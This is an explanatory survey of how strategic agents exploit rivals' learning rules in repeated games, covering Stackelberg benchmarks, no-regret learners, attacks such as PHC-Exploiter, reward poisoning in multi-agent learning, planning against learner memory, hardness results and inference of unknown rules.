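# How adversaries exploit the learning algorithms of their rivals in competitive multi-agent systems

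## What does it mean to exploit the way a rival learns?

In a competitive multi-agent system, several agents with different goals act in the same environment, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Many of these agents now use learning algorithms. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) lists advertising auctions, self-driving, automated trading and cyber-security as areas where these algorithms already interact.

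A learning agent adjusts its behaviour to what it has observed. This usually helps the agent, but it also means that a rival's moves affect what the agent does later. A rival that understands this can choose its moves with that effect in mind. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare such a rival to a pool shark, who plays badly until an opponent agrees to play for money and then plays well.

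An agent exploits a rival's learning rule when it does better by anticipating how the rival will adapt than it could by playing any one fixed strategy. The rival that adapts is the learner, and the agent that plans against its adaptation is the attacker (many papers write "optimizer"). The learning rule is the procedure that turns the learner's past observations into its next choice, including settings such as the learning rate. Over time, this rule changes the learner's policy, which is its way of choosing at a given moment.

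### Repeated games and their benchmarks

Theorists study the problem in repeated games, where the same players face the same choices every round. One of the simplest is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The learner wins a point if the coins match, and the attacker wins a point if they differ. Each cell of the table gives the attacker's payoff first and the learner's second.

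| | Learner: heads | Learner: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Attacker: tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A best response is an action that has the highest average payoff against a given strategy. If the attacker shows heads 70% of the time, the learner's best response is heads, which earns it an average of 0.4 points a round. The minimax value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies it is 0 for both players, and a player can guarantee it by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

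Outside zero-sum games, a player can sometimes do much better by committing to a strategy. The next table shows a slightly simplified version of a game from Ahmadi and colleagues.

| | Learner: left | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: top** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Attacker: bottom** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

The attacker scores more with bottom than with top, whatever the learner does. But if it always plays bottom, the learner learns to play left, and the attacker scores only 1 point a round. If the attacker instead commits to playing top slightly more than half the time, the learner's best response is right, and the attacker scores 10 points in almost half the rounds, for an average of nearly 5 points a round.

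This figure of 5 is the attacker's Stackelberg value: the best average payoff it can get by committing to one fixed mixed strategy $x$ and letting the learner best-respond. In symbols,

$$V = \max_{x}\ \max_{b \in BR(x)} u_A(x, b),$$

where $u_A$ is the attacker's payoff and $BR(x)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to $x$. The inner maximum settles ties in the attacker's favour. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, note, this convention belongs to the benchmark and implies nothing about how a real learner breaks ties. In zero-sum games the Stackelberg value and the minimax value coincide, so commitment brings no advantage in matching pennies.

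### Learning rules

A learning rule consists of a memory of past rounds, an update that changes the memory after each round, and a choice rule that turns the memory into an action. Learning rules differ mostly in how sharply the choice of action changes with the memory.

**Follow-the-leader** plays the action that would have earned the most so far:

$$b_t = \arg\max_{b} \sum_{s<t} u_L(a_s, b).$$

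Here $a_s$ is the attacker's action in round $s$ and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. The memory is a running total of payoff for each of the learner's actions. In matching pennies, a learner that wins by matching plays heads against an attacker that has shown heads six times and tails four times. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play, and machine-learning researchers call it empirical risk minimisation. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace fictitious play to work by Brown in 1951. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the rule is optimal if the rival's next action is a random draw from the record of its past actions, but a strategic rival doesn't choose its actions that way.

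**Multiplicative weights** gives every action a weight, starting at 1, and raises or lowers it a little after each round:

$$w_{t+1}(b) = w_t(b)\,\bigl(1 + \eta\, u_L(a_t, b)\bigr), \qquad p_t(b) = \frac{w_t(b)}{\sum_{b'} w_t(b')}.$$

The learner draws its action from the probabilities $p_t$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast these probabilities change. With $\eta = 0.1$, if the attacker plays heads once in matching pennies, the learner's weights move to 1.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails, which raises its probability of playing heads from 0.50 to 0.55.

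**Q-learning** suits games in which the situation itself changes as the players act. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,b)$ of the long-run payoff from taking action $b$ in state $s$. After it takes that action, receives payoff $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,b) \leftarrow Q(s,b) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(s',b') - Q(s,b)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight on future payoffs. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. This basic version does not model the opponent. Källström's *Multi-Agent Learning* describes two extensions that do. Minimax-Q values the next state by what the agent can guarantee against the move that hurts it most. A belief-based version weighs the opponent's possible moves by their estimated probabilities.

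### Regret, and the baseline for an attack

The standard yardstick for a learning rule is external regret, the gap between what the learner's best single action would have earned in hindsight and what the learner actually earned:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b_t).$$

Suppose the attacker alternates between top and bottom, starting with top, and the learner uses follow-the-leader, breaking ties towards the left. The learner then plays left whenever the attacker plays top and right whenever the attacker plays bottom, so it earns nothing in any round. Playing either column throughout would have earned it about half a point a round, so its regret grows by half a point a round on average.

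A rule is "no-regret" if regret per round goes to zero whatever the rival does. Follow-the-leader does not meet this definition, because the alternating attacker keeps its regret per round from going to zero. Multiplicative weights does, with a suitable learning rate. Freund and Schapire proved in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* that a player using the method has an average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy against any opponent.

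The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. It takes the attacker's sequence of moves as given and asks how well the learner did against that sequence. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis observe, it contains little information about what an attacker can achieve by choosing the sequence strategically. (Swap regret, a stricter measure, closes part of this gap.)

Against a no-regret learner, the attacker's natural baseline is its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that, under a mild condition on the game, an attacker can earn an average arbitrarily close to this value against any such learner by repeating one fixed mixed strategy. The learner soon settles on its best response, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive it. The gain from manipulation is whatever the attacker earns beyond the Stackelberg value by changing its play over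 time, which Ahmadi and colleagues call the "deception bonus".

### Attacks on a trained policy, on the data and on the learning rule

An agent that never changes can still lose to an opponent that has studied it. Usually, the victim's developer trains a policy, freezes it and deploys it, and the attacker then plays against it many times to find its mistakes. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain in *SUB-PLAY* that freezing the victim simplifies the attacker's problem because the victim becomes part of the environment, so the attacker can apply ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They cite policies that were trained against superhuman Go programs and succeed in more than 77% of games against them, but lose to Go enthusiasts. These attacks exploit flaws left by the victim's training. Ma and colleagues suggest periodic updates as one protection, but if the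 updates draw on play against the attacker, the attacker can influence what the victim learns.

An attacker with access to the learner's data can corrupt its rewards or observations. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that corrupting one agent can be enough to mislead a whole group. They studied strongly monotone games, a class that includes Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. Each of these games has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Several known learning algorithms bring the players to this equilibrium.

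The attacker picks a victim and constructs a false payoff function whose peak lies a fixed distance from the victim's true best response. After every round, it adjusts the payoff the victim observes to match the false function. The victim drifts towards the false peak, the other agents adapt to the victim, and the whole group settles away from the equilibrium. The false and true functions agree at the false peak, so the adjustments shrink as the victim approaches it, and their total size grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

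The theorem covers any set of learning rules that converges to the equilibrium at a polynomial rate, provided that the victim's payoff function is smooth enough and the shift is small enough. The guaranteed displacement can be slight; with $n$ firms in Cournot competition, it is of the order of $1/n$. Yao and colleagues also analysed two learning algorithms in detail and found that the faster the players converge, the less corruption they tolerate.

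Steering requires no access to the learner's data or code. The attacker makes only moves that the game allows, the learner observes them correctly, and the learning rule works as its designer intended. A move that shifts the learner's behaviour may earn little in the round itself, so the attacker often sacrifices immediate payoff for more favourable behaviour later, as *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) describes. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) traces the learner's weakness to its memory. Totals built up over many rounds change slowly, so the learner can keep responding to a pattern of play that the attacker has already abandoned. Of these attacks, only steering exploits adaptation through play alone, and it is the hardest to forbid because each of the attacker's moves is legitimate on its own.

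### What the attacker knows

Much of the theory assumes a well-informed attacker. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, for example, assume it knows both players' payoff tables and the learner's exact update rule. Real attackers will usually know less, and how this limits them depends on which information they lack.

An attacker that knows the learner's rule knows in which direction its own moves push the learner. In matching pennies, the more often the attacker plays heads, the more often a learner using any of the rules above will play heads. This general knowledge is sometimes enough to exploit the learner. Deng and colleagues found a plan that works against every mean-based rule. Under a mean-based rule, such as multiplicative weights, the learner almost never plays an action whose past total payoff is clearly below that of the best action.

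The attacker can use the learner's parameters to work out how long it will take to change the learner's behavior. A learner with a high learning rate or a short memory adapts after a few rounds, while a slow one may need thousands.

The learner's current state is the content of its memory. For follow-the-leader and multiplicative weights, an attacker that knows the learner's payoffs can reconstruct this state from its own past moves, because the learner's running totals depend only on those payoffs and moves. A Q-learner's state is harder to reconstruct because its estimates also depend on which actions it happened to try.

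Even an attacker with all this information may not know the learner's next random draw. In matching pennies, an attacker that knows only that the learner will show heads with probability 0.55 can show tails and win 0.1 points a round on average, whereas one that knows the draw wins a full point every round. Arora and colleagues note that their bound for multiplicative weights holds even against an attacker that knows the current probabilities. No bound of this kind is possible against an attacker that knows the draw, because the learner would lose every round of matching pennies, while one of the two fixed actions would at least have broken even over the same rounds.

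At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker that does not know the learner's payoffs and knows only that the learner uses a no-regret rule. They proved that such an attacker can fall short of its Stackelberg value even when it has narrowed the learner's payoffs to two possible tables. Whatever method it uses, some no-regret learner holds it below that value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacker receives advice about the learner's algorithm.

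### The attacker's gain and the learner's loss

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses. In other games the two amounts can be unrelated, so an attacker that maximizes its own gain may behave differently from one that maximizes the learner's loss.

In the game of top and bottom, the attacker can hurt the learner without earning more itself. Against follow-the-leader, no sequence of moves earns the attacker more than 5 points a round on average, because each round that pays 10 requires its own earlier round of top, which paid nothing. The attacker reaches this limit by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second, and the learner then averages about half a point a round, as it would under commitment. The attacker also reaches the limit by alternating between top and bottom, but then the learner earns nothing.

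A game from Deng and colleagues has the opposite property. In the table, $\varepsilon$ stands for a small positive payoff.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: top** | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Attacker: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can earn more against a mean-based learner by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. During the first half, left builds up a small lead and middle falls far behind. After the switch, left quickly loses its lead. Middle is the best response to bottom, but making up its deficit takes the whole second half, so the learner plays right, and the attacker collects 2 points in nearly every remaining round.

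| Game | Attacker's play | Attacker's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom, two columns | Best fixed mix | 5 | 0.5 |
| | Top, then bottom | 5 | 0.5 |
| | Alternating | 5 | 0 |
| Top and bottom, three columns | Best fixed mix | 0 | 0 |
| | Top, then bottom | 1 | 0 |

In the three-column game, the attacker gains a point a round, and the learner earns about as much as it would have against the best fixed mix. The learner's regret is close to zero because none of its three actions, played throughout, would have done noticeably better. But if it had recognised the switch and moved to the middle column, it would have done better, averaging about half a point a round, and the attacker would have lost heavily. Whether the attack harmed the learner therefore depends on whether one compares its payoff with what it would have earned against a rival that never varied its strategy,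 or with what it could have earned by responding well to the rival it faced.

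## How does an attack work when the rival's learning rule is known?

A deterministic learning rule always produces the same move from the same memory. An attacker that knows the rule can therefore predict the learner's next move by running its own copy on the history of the game.

In matching pennies, an attacker can win every round if it knows that the learner uses follow-the-leader and shows heads whenever its totals for heads and tails are equal. Before each round, the attacker works out which side the learner will show and shows the other.

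| Round | Attacker's record so far | Learner shows | Attacker shows | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 heads, 0 tails | heads | tails | +1 |
| 2 | 0 heads, 1 tails | tails | heads | +1 |
| 3 | 1 heads, 1 tails | heads | tails | +1 |
| 4 | 1 heads, 2 tails | tails | heads | +1 |
| 5 | 2 heads, 2 tails | heads | tails | +1 |
| 6 | 2 heads, 3 tails | tails | heads | +1 |

The pattern repeats until the game ends. The attacker averages 1 point a round, the maximum possible, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

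The attacker doesn't have to sacrifice anything here, because the move that wins each round also sets up the next prediction. But if the learner tosses a coin whenever its totals are level, the attacker can predict only every second round, and the attacker's average score falls to half a point. A more sophisticated forecasting method would not help a learner that stays deterministic, because an attacker that can simulate the method wins every round of matching pennies.

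### Luring a learner that adapts slowly

Many learning rules randomise their moves, so an attacker that knows the rule knows at most the probability of each possible next move. It can still exploit the rival if those probabilities change slowly. In *Playing is believing* (2001), Chang and Kaelbling described such an attack, which they named PHC-Exploiter.

The target is policy hill climbing (PHC), a relative of Q-learning that can learn mixed strategies. A PHC learner estimates the payoff of each action and, after every round, shifts a small fixed amount of probability, $\delta$, towards the action with the highest estimate. With $\delta = 0.001$, it takes 1,000 rounds to go from always showing tails to always showing heads. The rule suits an opponent whose policy never changes, but it cannot detect that the attacker keeps reversing direction.

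PHC-Exploiter repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the learner's current mixed strategy from the learner's recent actions.
2. It compares this estimate with an earlier one to work out how fast the learner is moving.
3. It checks whether it is winning, meaning that its current policy earns more against the learner's estimated strategy than its own equilibrium strategy would.
4. While it is winning, it plays its best action all the time. While it is losing, it adjusts its policy gradually, at the learner's own speed.

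Chang and Kaelbling call this cycle of attack "bluff and bash". The attacker plays a decoy policy while the learner drifts towards the best response to it, then switches at once to a policy that beats that response. The attacker is already preparing its next switch by the time the learner has adapted.

The profit in matching pennies follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the attacker's probability of heads and $y$ the learner's. The attacker's expected payoff in a round is

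$$R(x,y) = -(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

It is convenient to measure time in units of $1/\delta$ rounds, so that the learner's probability can change by 1 in one unit.

The winning stretch begins when the learner always shows heads. The attacker switches to always showing tails, so $x = 0$, and the learner starts moving towards tails, so $y = 1 - t$. The attacker earns a full point a round at first, and its advantage shrinks to nothing as the learner reaches an even mix:

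$$\int_0^{1/2} (1-2t)\,dt = \frac14.$$

The learner then keeps going, because the attacker is still showing mostly tails. During this losing stretch, the attacker moves gradually from always tails to an even mix, so $x = t$ and $y = \tfrac12 - t$:

$$\int_0^{1/2} -2t(1-2t)\,dt = -\frac{1}{12}.$$

By the end of this stretch, the learner always shows tails. The attacker then switches to always showing heads, and both stretches repeat with heads and tails swapped. Over the full cycle, the attacker earns $2\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{12}\right) = \tfrac13$ in two units of time, an average of $\tfrac16$ of a point per round. The learning rate cancels out, so a slower learner makes the cycle longer without changing the average.

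Chang and Kaelbling treat $\tfrac16$ as an upper bound on what their algorithm can earn, because the calculation assumes that the attacker always knows the learner's exact strategy and speed. Other attacks could earn more. A PHC learner shifts its strategy at full speed however small the advantage, so an attacker that favoured tails only very slightly during the losing stretch would lose almost nothing there and would average nearly $\tfrac14$ under the same assumptions.

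In Chang and Kaelbling's experiment, the attacker had to estimate both quantities from a window of 5,000 rounds of the learner's play. The learner used WoLF-PHC, a variant that takes small steps when it is winning and large ones when it is losing. Over 100,000 rounds the attacker gained an average of 0.08 points a round, about half the bound. Chang and Kaelbling attribute the shortfall to the estimation. The variant's uneven steps may also have contributed, since they prolong the stretch in which the attacker loses and the calculation leaves them out.

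In a zero-sum game, an attacker facing a no-regret rule such as multiplicative weights can average no more than the equilibrium payoff, or minimax value, in the long run.

### Treating the learner's memory as a state

Chang and Kaelbling designed their cycle by hand for one family of learners. A more general method treats the learner as part of the attacker's environment. Each of the attacker's moves earns an immediate payoff and changes the learner's memory, which determines what the attacker can earn later. The attacker's problem is therefore a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states, with the learner's memory as the state.

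Let $M$ be that memory, $p(M)$ the mixed strategy the learner draws from it, and $M'$ the memory after the attacker plays $a$. If the update depends only on the attacker's moves, the most the attacker can earn from round $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(M) = \max_a \bigl[\,u_A(a, p(M)) + V_{t+1}(M')\,\bigr].$$

The attacker solves the last round first and works backwards. The method is exact, and the computation it requires depends mainly on how many different memories the learner can have.

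Ahmadi and colleagues studied learners whose choice depends only on how often the attacker has played each action. Follow-the-leader and multiplicative weights both belong to this class, since neither depends on the order of the attacker's moves. The attacker therefore needs only one table entry for each combination of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the table has about 500,000 entries, compared with $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of moves. The running time grows as $T^{k}$ for $T$ rounds and $k$ attacker actions. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the table would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$ entries, far too many to compute.

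A learner that remembers only the last $m$ moves requires a different table. The attacker must track the order of those moves to know which one the learner will forget next. There are $k^m$ possible memories, so a learner that remembers ten moves in a two-action game has 1,024 of them. In a long game, the attacker can find and play the repeating sequence of moves with the highest average payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the attacker's total payoff then falls short of the best possible plan's by at most a fixed amount, however long the game lasts.

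For learners with longer memories, the attacker can use a plan that takes less computation and guarantees at least half of the best total, provided the attacker's payoffs are never negative. The plan divides the game into blocks as long as the learner's memory. The attacker uses one block to fill the memory with suitable moves and the next to profit from them. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks must contain at least half of the best total, so the attacker can profit in the better set and use the other to prepare.

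### Planning against fictitious play

A learner that never forgets keeps counts that grow without limit, so an attacker planning for an endless game would need an infinite table. *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* (Munoz de Cote and Jennings, 2010) shows how to avoid this in games with two actions per player. Its example game resembles matching pennies with unequal stakes.

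| | Learner: 1 | Learner: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: 1** | −1, +1 | +2, −2 |
| **Attacker: 2** | +2, −2 | −2, +2 |

The attacker can guarantee its minimax value of 2/7 of a point per round, about 0.29, by playing action 1 with probability 4/7.

Suppose first that the learner remembers only the attacker's last two moves. The attacker then faces four possible memories and can win 2 points in every round by repeating the sequence 2, 1, 1. After two 1s, the learner plays 1 and the attacker plays 2. After a 1 and a 2, in either order, action 1 makes up half of the learner's record, which is below 4/7, so the learner plays 2 and the attacker plays 1.

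A learner with unlimited memory changes its preferred action when action 1's share of the attacker's past moves crosses 4/7. At exactly 4/7, the learner is indifferent and, in this version, tosses a coin. If the attacker then plays action 1 in four of the next seven rounds, the share returns to 4/7 and the learner responds exactly as it did seven rounds earlier, even though the counts have grown. The attacker therefore only has to track its position within a seven-round cycle, which takes 20 states.

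There are 35 ways to order four 1s and three 2s, and the attacker's score depends on which one it uses. With the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, the attacker earns half a point on average in the first round, when the learner tosses its coin. The attacker's first move tips the learner towards action 1, the next tips it back, and so on, so the attacker wins 2 points in each of the remaining six rounds. It earns 12.5 points in total, or about 1.79 a round, compared with only 0.29 a round if it played the same proportions in random order. The attacker's whole gain comes from the order of its actions, which fictitious play discards even though it records their proportions correctly.

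The attacker first has to bring the learner to the tipping point. In Munoz de Cote and Jennings's method, the attacker repeats one action until the learner switches, then alternates between actions to find exactly where the point lies. Some games have no such point because one of the learner's actions is always better than the other. In those games, the attacker's best plan is to respond to that action forever.

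### Planning against gradient learners and Q-learners

Other learning rules store quantities that vary continuously, so the attacker can't list every possible state and has to approximate.

In *MB-AIM-FSI*, Chakraborty and Sen (2008) considered learners that adjust their mixed strategy in the direction that raises their payoff, taking larger steps when the payoff rises more steeply. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against a simulation of the learner, using the learner's current mixed strategy and the attacker's last move as the state. They tested the attacker on the 57 structurally distinct two-by-two games in which the players disagree about the best outcome.

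In most of these games, the attacker earned more than it would have by using the learner's own rule. The largest improvements came in games with several equilibria. In chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, two copies of the learning rule averaged close to 2 points each, while the attacker averaged close to 4 by holding firm until the learner gave in. But this is not a gain from manipulation as defined above, because the attacker only reached its Stackelberg value, the 4 points it would also earn by committing to hold firm from the start.

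Matching pennies separates the two effects because commitment gives no advantage in that game. The attacker's best plan earned an average of 0 against a gradient learner, which moves in proportion to how far the attacker's play departs from an even mix. The attacker's payoff in a round is proportional to the same quantity, so the attacker loses as much while luring the learner away from an even mix as it can win while the learner moves back. If the learner also takes smaller steps when it is winning, as under one of the rules tested, the attacker loses even more by luring it. A PHC learner lacks this protection because its steps are the same size however little the attacker gives up to lure it.

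*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) applies the same idea to a version of Q-learning with a single payoff estimate for each action. The attacker knows the payoffs and sees both players' actions, so it can keep an exact copy of these estimates. To make the number of states finite, the attacker divides the range of each estimate into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 states for a learner with two actions.

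This rounding introduces an error in the value of the attacker's plan, which Arslantas and colleagues prove is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{|B|}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max|u|.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest rounding error, $|B|$ is the number of learner actions, $\tau$ sets how often the learner experiments, $\gamma$ is the attacker's weight on future payoffs, and $\max|u|$ is the largest payoff in the game. The bound shows that a fine enough grid gives a nearly optimal plan. At the paper's settings ($\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.8$), however, the bound is too loose to be useful, because for a two-action game with payoffs between 0 and 1 it allows an error of about 177, while the attacker's total discounted payoff cannot exceed 5. The evidence that the plan works comes from the simulations.

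| Game | Attacker also uses Q-learning | Attacker plans |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1041 | 0.2051 |
| Random zero-sum game, four actions each | 0.4465 | 0.5340 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. Against the planning attacker, cooperation fell to 60%, because the attacker induced the learner to cooperate while the attacker defected. This is probably a true gain from manipulation, since the attacker's Stackelberg value in this game is only the payoff from mutual defection, and two agents that cooperate 95% of the time should earn more than that.

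The zero-sum result is harder to interpret. Arslantas and colleagues compare the attacker's payoff with that of a Q-learner in the same role, rather than with the minimax value, so some of the improvement may come simply from playing a better strategy than the Q-learner's.

The attacker also played games with two Q-learners. When its interests were opposed to theirs, planning reduced its average loss from 0.1470 to 0.0810. When all three agents had the same interests, planning raised each agent's average payoff from 0.1593 to 0.2396, so steering a learner can also benefit that learner.

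Another experiment indicates how rough these figures are. The attacker faced two Q-learners, one of which had payoffs exactly opposite to the attacker's. When that opponent switched from Q-learning to planning, its average payoff fell slightly, from −0.4995 to −0.5092. With exact calculations, an optimal defensive plan cannot do worse than Q-learning does against an attacker's best reply, so the drop probably comes from the approximation, which used only 20 intervals per estimate when there were two Q-learners.

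### How much the attacker can gain

The value of a perfect plan depends heavily on the game. Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate how much it varies with small games against a follow-the-leader learner, including matching pennies with an extra column that lets the learner sit out.

| | Learner: heads | Learner: tails | Learner: sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: heads** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, $\varepsilon/T$ |
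| **Attacker: tails** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, $\varepsilon/T$ |

Sitting out all $T$ rounds gives the learner a total of $\varepsilon$, which is less than 1 point. That is still better than the zero it would average by playing against an even mix of heads and tails, so the learner sits out if the attacker commits to an even mix. If the attacker commits to anything else, the learner can win by matching. The attacker's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

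Now suppose the attacker alternates, starting with tails, and the learner breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column.

| Round | Learner's totals (heads, tails) | Learner plays | Attacker plays | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | heads | tails | +1 |
| 2 | −1, +1 | tails | heads | +1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | sit out | tails | 0 |
| 4 | −1, +1 | tails | heads | +1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | sit out | tails | 0 |
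| 6 | −1, +1 | tails | heads | +1 |

In round 1, all three totals are zero, and the learner plays heads. By round 3, sitting out has a tiny positive total, which decides the choice whenever heads and tails are tied. From then on, the attacker wins every other round, so its total gain grows by about half a point per round. No plan can do much better, because each win uses up a lead that the attacker had to create in an earlier round, and after round 1, creating a lead gains the attacker no points at best.

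The attacker can also make a large gain in a single round. Ahmadi and colleagues add a third row that gives the attacker a large payoff $B$, at the learner's expense, if the learner sits out, and gives both players zero otherwise. An attacker committed to a fixed strategy could play this row only very rarely, because the learner would otherwise stop sitting out, and its total over the whole game would be about $\varepsilon$. Against follow-the-leader, the attacker plays tails, then heads, and then gains $B$ by playing the new row in round 3, when the learner first sits out. The learner never sits out again, and the attacker wins a point in every remaining round, as in ordinary matching pennies.

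Some gains take much longer to prepare. In another of their games, the attacker has five actions and can earn something only if the learner's totals for six of its seven actions all return to zero at once. The payoffs are built from the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, and the attacker cannot collect before round 12,901, so an attacker that looked only a few hundred rounds ahead would see no gain to pursue.

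In some games, the attacker gains nothing. If one of the learner's actions is best whatever the attacker does, follow-the-leader plays it in every round. The attacker cannot make the learner switch, even if another of the learner's actions would give the attacker a payoff of 10.

In the game of top and bottom described earlier, an attacker that always chose the best immediate reply would earn 1 point a round instead of its Stackelberg value of 5. Ahmadi and colleagues leave the large payoff in their version of this game unspecified, so the loss from short-sighted play can be arbitrarily large. An attacker may therefore need to plan ahead even in a game where manipulating the learner earns no more than committing to a fixed strategy.

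To see what is typical, they drew payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and computed the attacker's best plan against follow-the-leader in 500 games for each setting. The gain from manipulation was consistently small in general games and much larger in zero-sum games, where it also rose with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The zero-sum result is partly due to the learner's determinism, because the attacker knows the next move exactly and, with more actions to choose from, is more likely to have a very good reply to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of being predictable than of how well luring works against learners that randomise.

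### When the best plan is hard to compute

The tables described above grow quickly with the number of actions, and probably no method avoids this in general. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game. In the hardest games, any efficient algorithm falls short of the best plan by at least a constant amount per round, even when the learner adapts very slowly.

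The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city once and return home by the best route, into a game. The attacker's actions are roads between cities. The learner can choose the same roads, and multiplicative weights favours the road that would have earned it the most points so far. The attacker earns points mainly by playing a road that starts where the learner's road ends, so it has to repeat one road until the learner follows, then move on to the next. If it uses the same city too often, the learner switches to a different kind of action, and the attacker earns almost nothing from then on. The best plan is therefore a tour through all the cities, and an attacker that could reliably find nearly optimal plans could also find nearly optimal tours.

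Ahmadi and colleagues proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total payoff against a rival that uses follow-the-leader is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. They left open whether the problem stays hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with the number of rounds.

These theorems offer a learner little protection in a small game, because they concern games that get larger as the number of rounds $T$ increases. In the construction of Assos and colleagues, the number of actions grows as a power of $T$. If each player has only two or three actions, the attacker can fill in the table of counts and find the best plan exactly. Assos and colleagues also cite efficient methods for planning against multiplicative weights in two-action games, against learners with short memories, and in some auctions, where the structure of the game simplifies the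 search.

In larger games, the attacker may still profit without finding the best plan. The central step in the proof by Assos and colleagues, which gives the learner an artificial starting history, rules out efficient algorithms that guarantee more than 1,069/1,070 of the best total, so an attacker could earn 99% of it without contradicting the result. The theorem for follow-the-leader rules out guarantees of much smaller fractions, but it too concerns worst-case games. In matching pennies, the attacker beats follow-the-leader by looking one move ahead.

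## How can an attacker infer a learning rule it has not been told?

The plans in the previous section assume that the attacker can simulate the learner's rule. An attacker that doesn't know the rule has to infer it from the learner's moves. It may not know the rule's family (such as follow-the-leader or Q-learning), its parameters (such as learning rate or memory length), or the payoffs the learner is trying to maximise. PHC-Exploiter faced a fairly easy version of this problem because it knew the family and the payoffs, and had to estimate only the learner's current strategy and learning rate.

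### What the learner's moves reveal

The algorithm's family determines which features of the history the learner responds to, its parameters determine how quickly the learner responds, and the payoffs determine which action the learner moves towards. An attacker that repeats one fixed mixed strategy learns little about the family or the parameters, because every no-regret learner eventually plays a best response to it. To learn more, the attacker has to change its play and measure how quickly the learner reacts.

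Suppose the learner in matching pennies uses follow-the-leader, and the attacker wants to know whether it remembers the whole game or only the last ten rounds. The attacker shows heads 100 times and then switches to tails. A learner with a ten-round memory follows after five or six rounds, while one that remembers the whole game keeps showing heads for about 100. The attacker loses about 100 points during the run of heads, then wins them back if the learner remembers the whole game, but recovers only five or six if its memory is short. With a run of 20 heads, the attacker could distinguish the two cases nearly as well and would lose only about 20 points during the run.

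Some differences between learners do not affect their moves, so an attacker cannot detect them by watching. For example, multiplicative weights multiplies every payoff by the learning rate, so doubling a learner's payoffs and halving its learning rate leaves its behavior unchanged. An attacker that knows its own payoffs can ignore this ambiguity, since its plan depends only on how the learner will respond.

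An attacker that doesn't know its own payoffs may be unable to exploit an opponent even when it can predict every move. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, consider an attacker that sees its opponent's moves but never the score. One possible opponent plays the best response to the attacker's last move in rock-paper-scissors. Another plays the worst response in a reversed game, where rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Both opponents respond to each move in the same way, such as playing paper after rock, so the attacker can't tell which game it is playing, though seeing its own score once would be enough. Because the reply that wins in one game loses in the other, the attacker cannot guarantee an average score above zero.

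### Narrowing down the candidates

An attacker with a list of candidate rules can identify a deterministic learner's rule by elimination. Ahmadi and colleagues sketch a method for count-based rules that depend only on the last $m$ moves. The attacker repeatedly plays $m$ moves to which at least two candidates would respond differently, observes the learner's response, and eliminates every candidate that doesn't match it. With $|F|$ candidates, this takes at most on the order of $m|F|$ rounds, after which the attacker can compute the best plan against the remaining rule.

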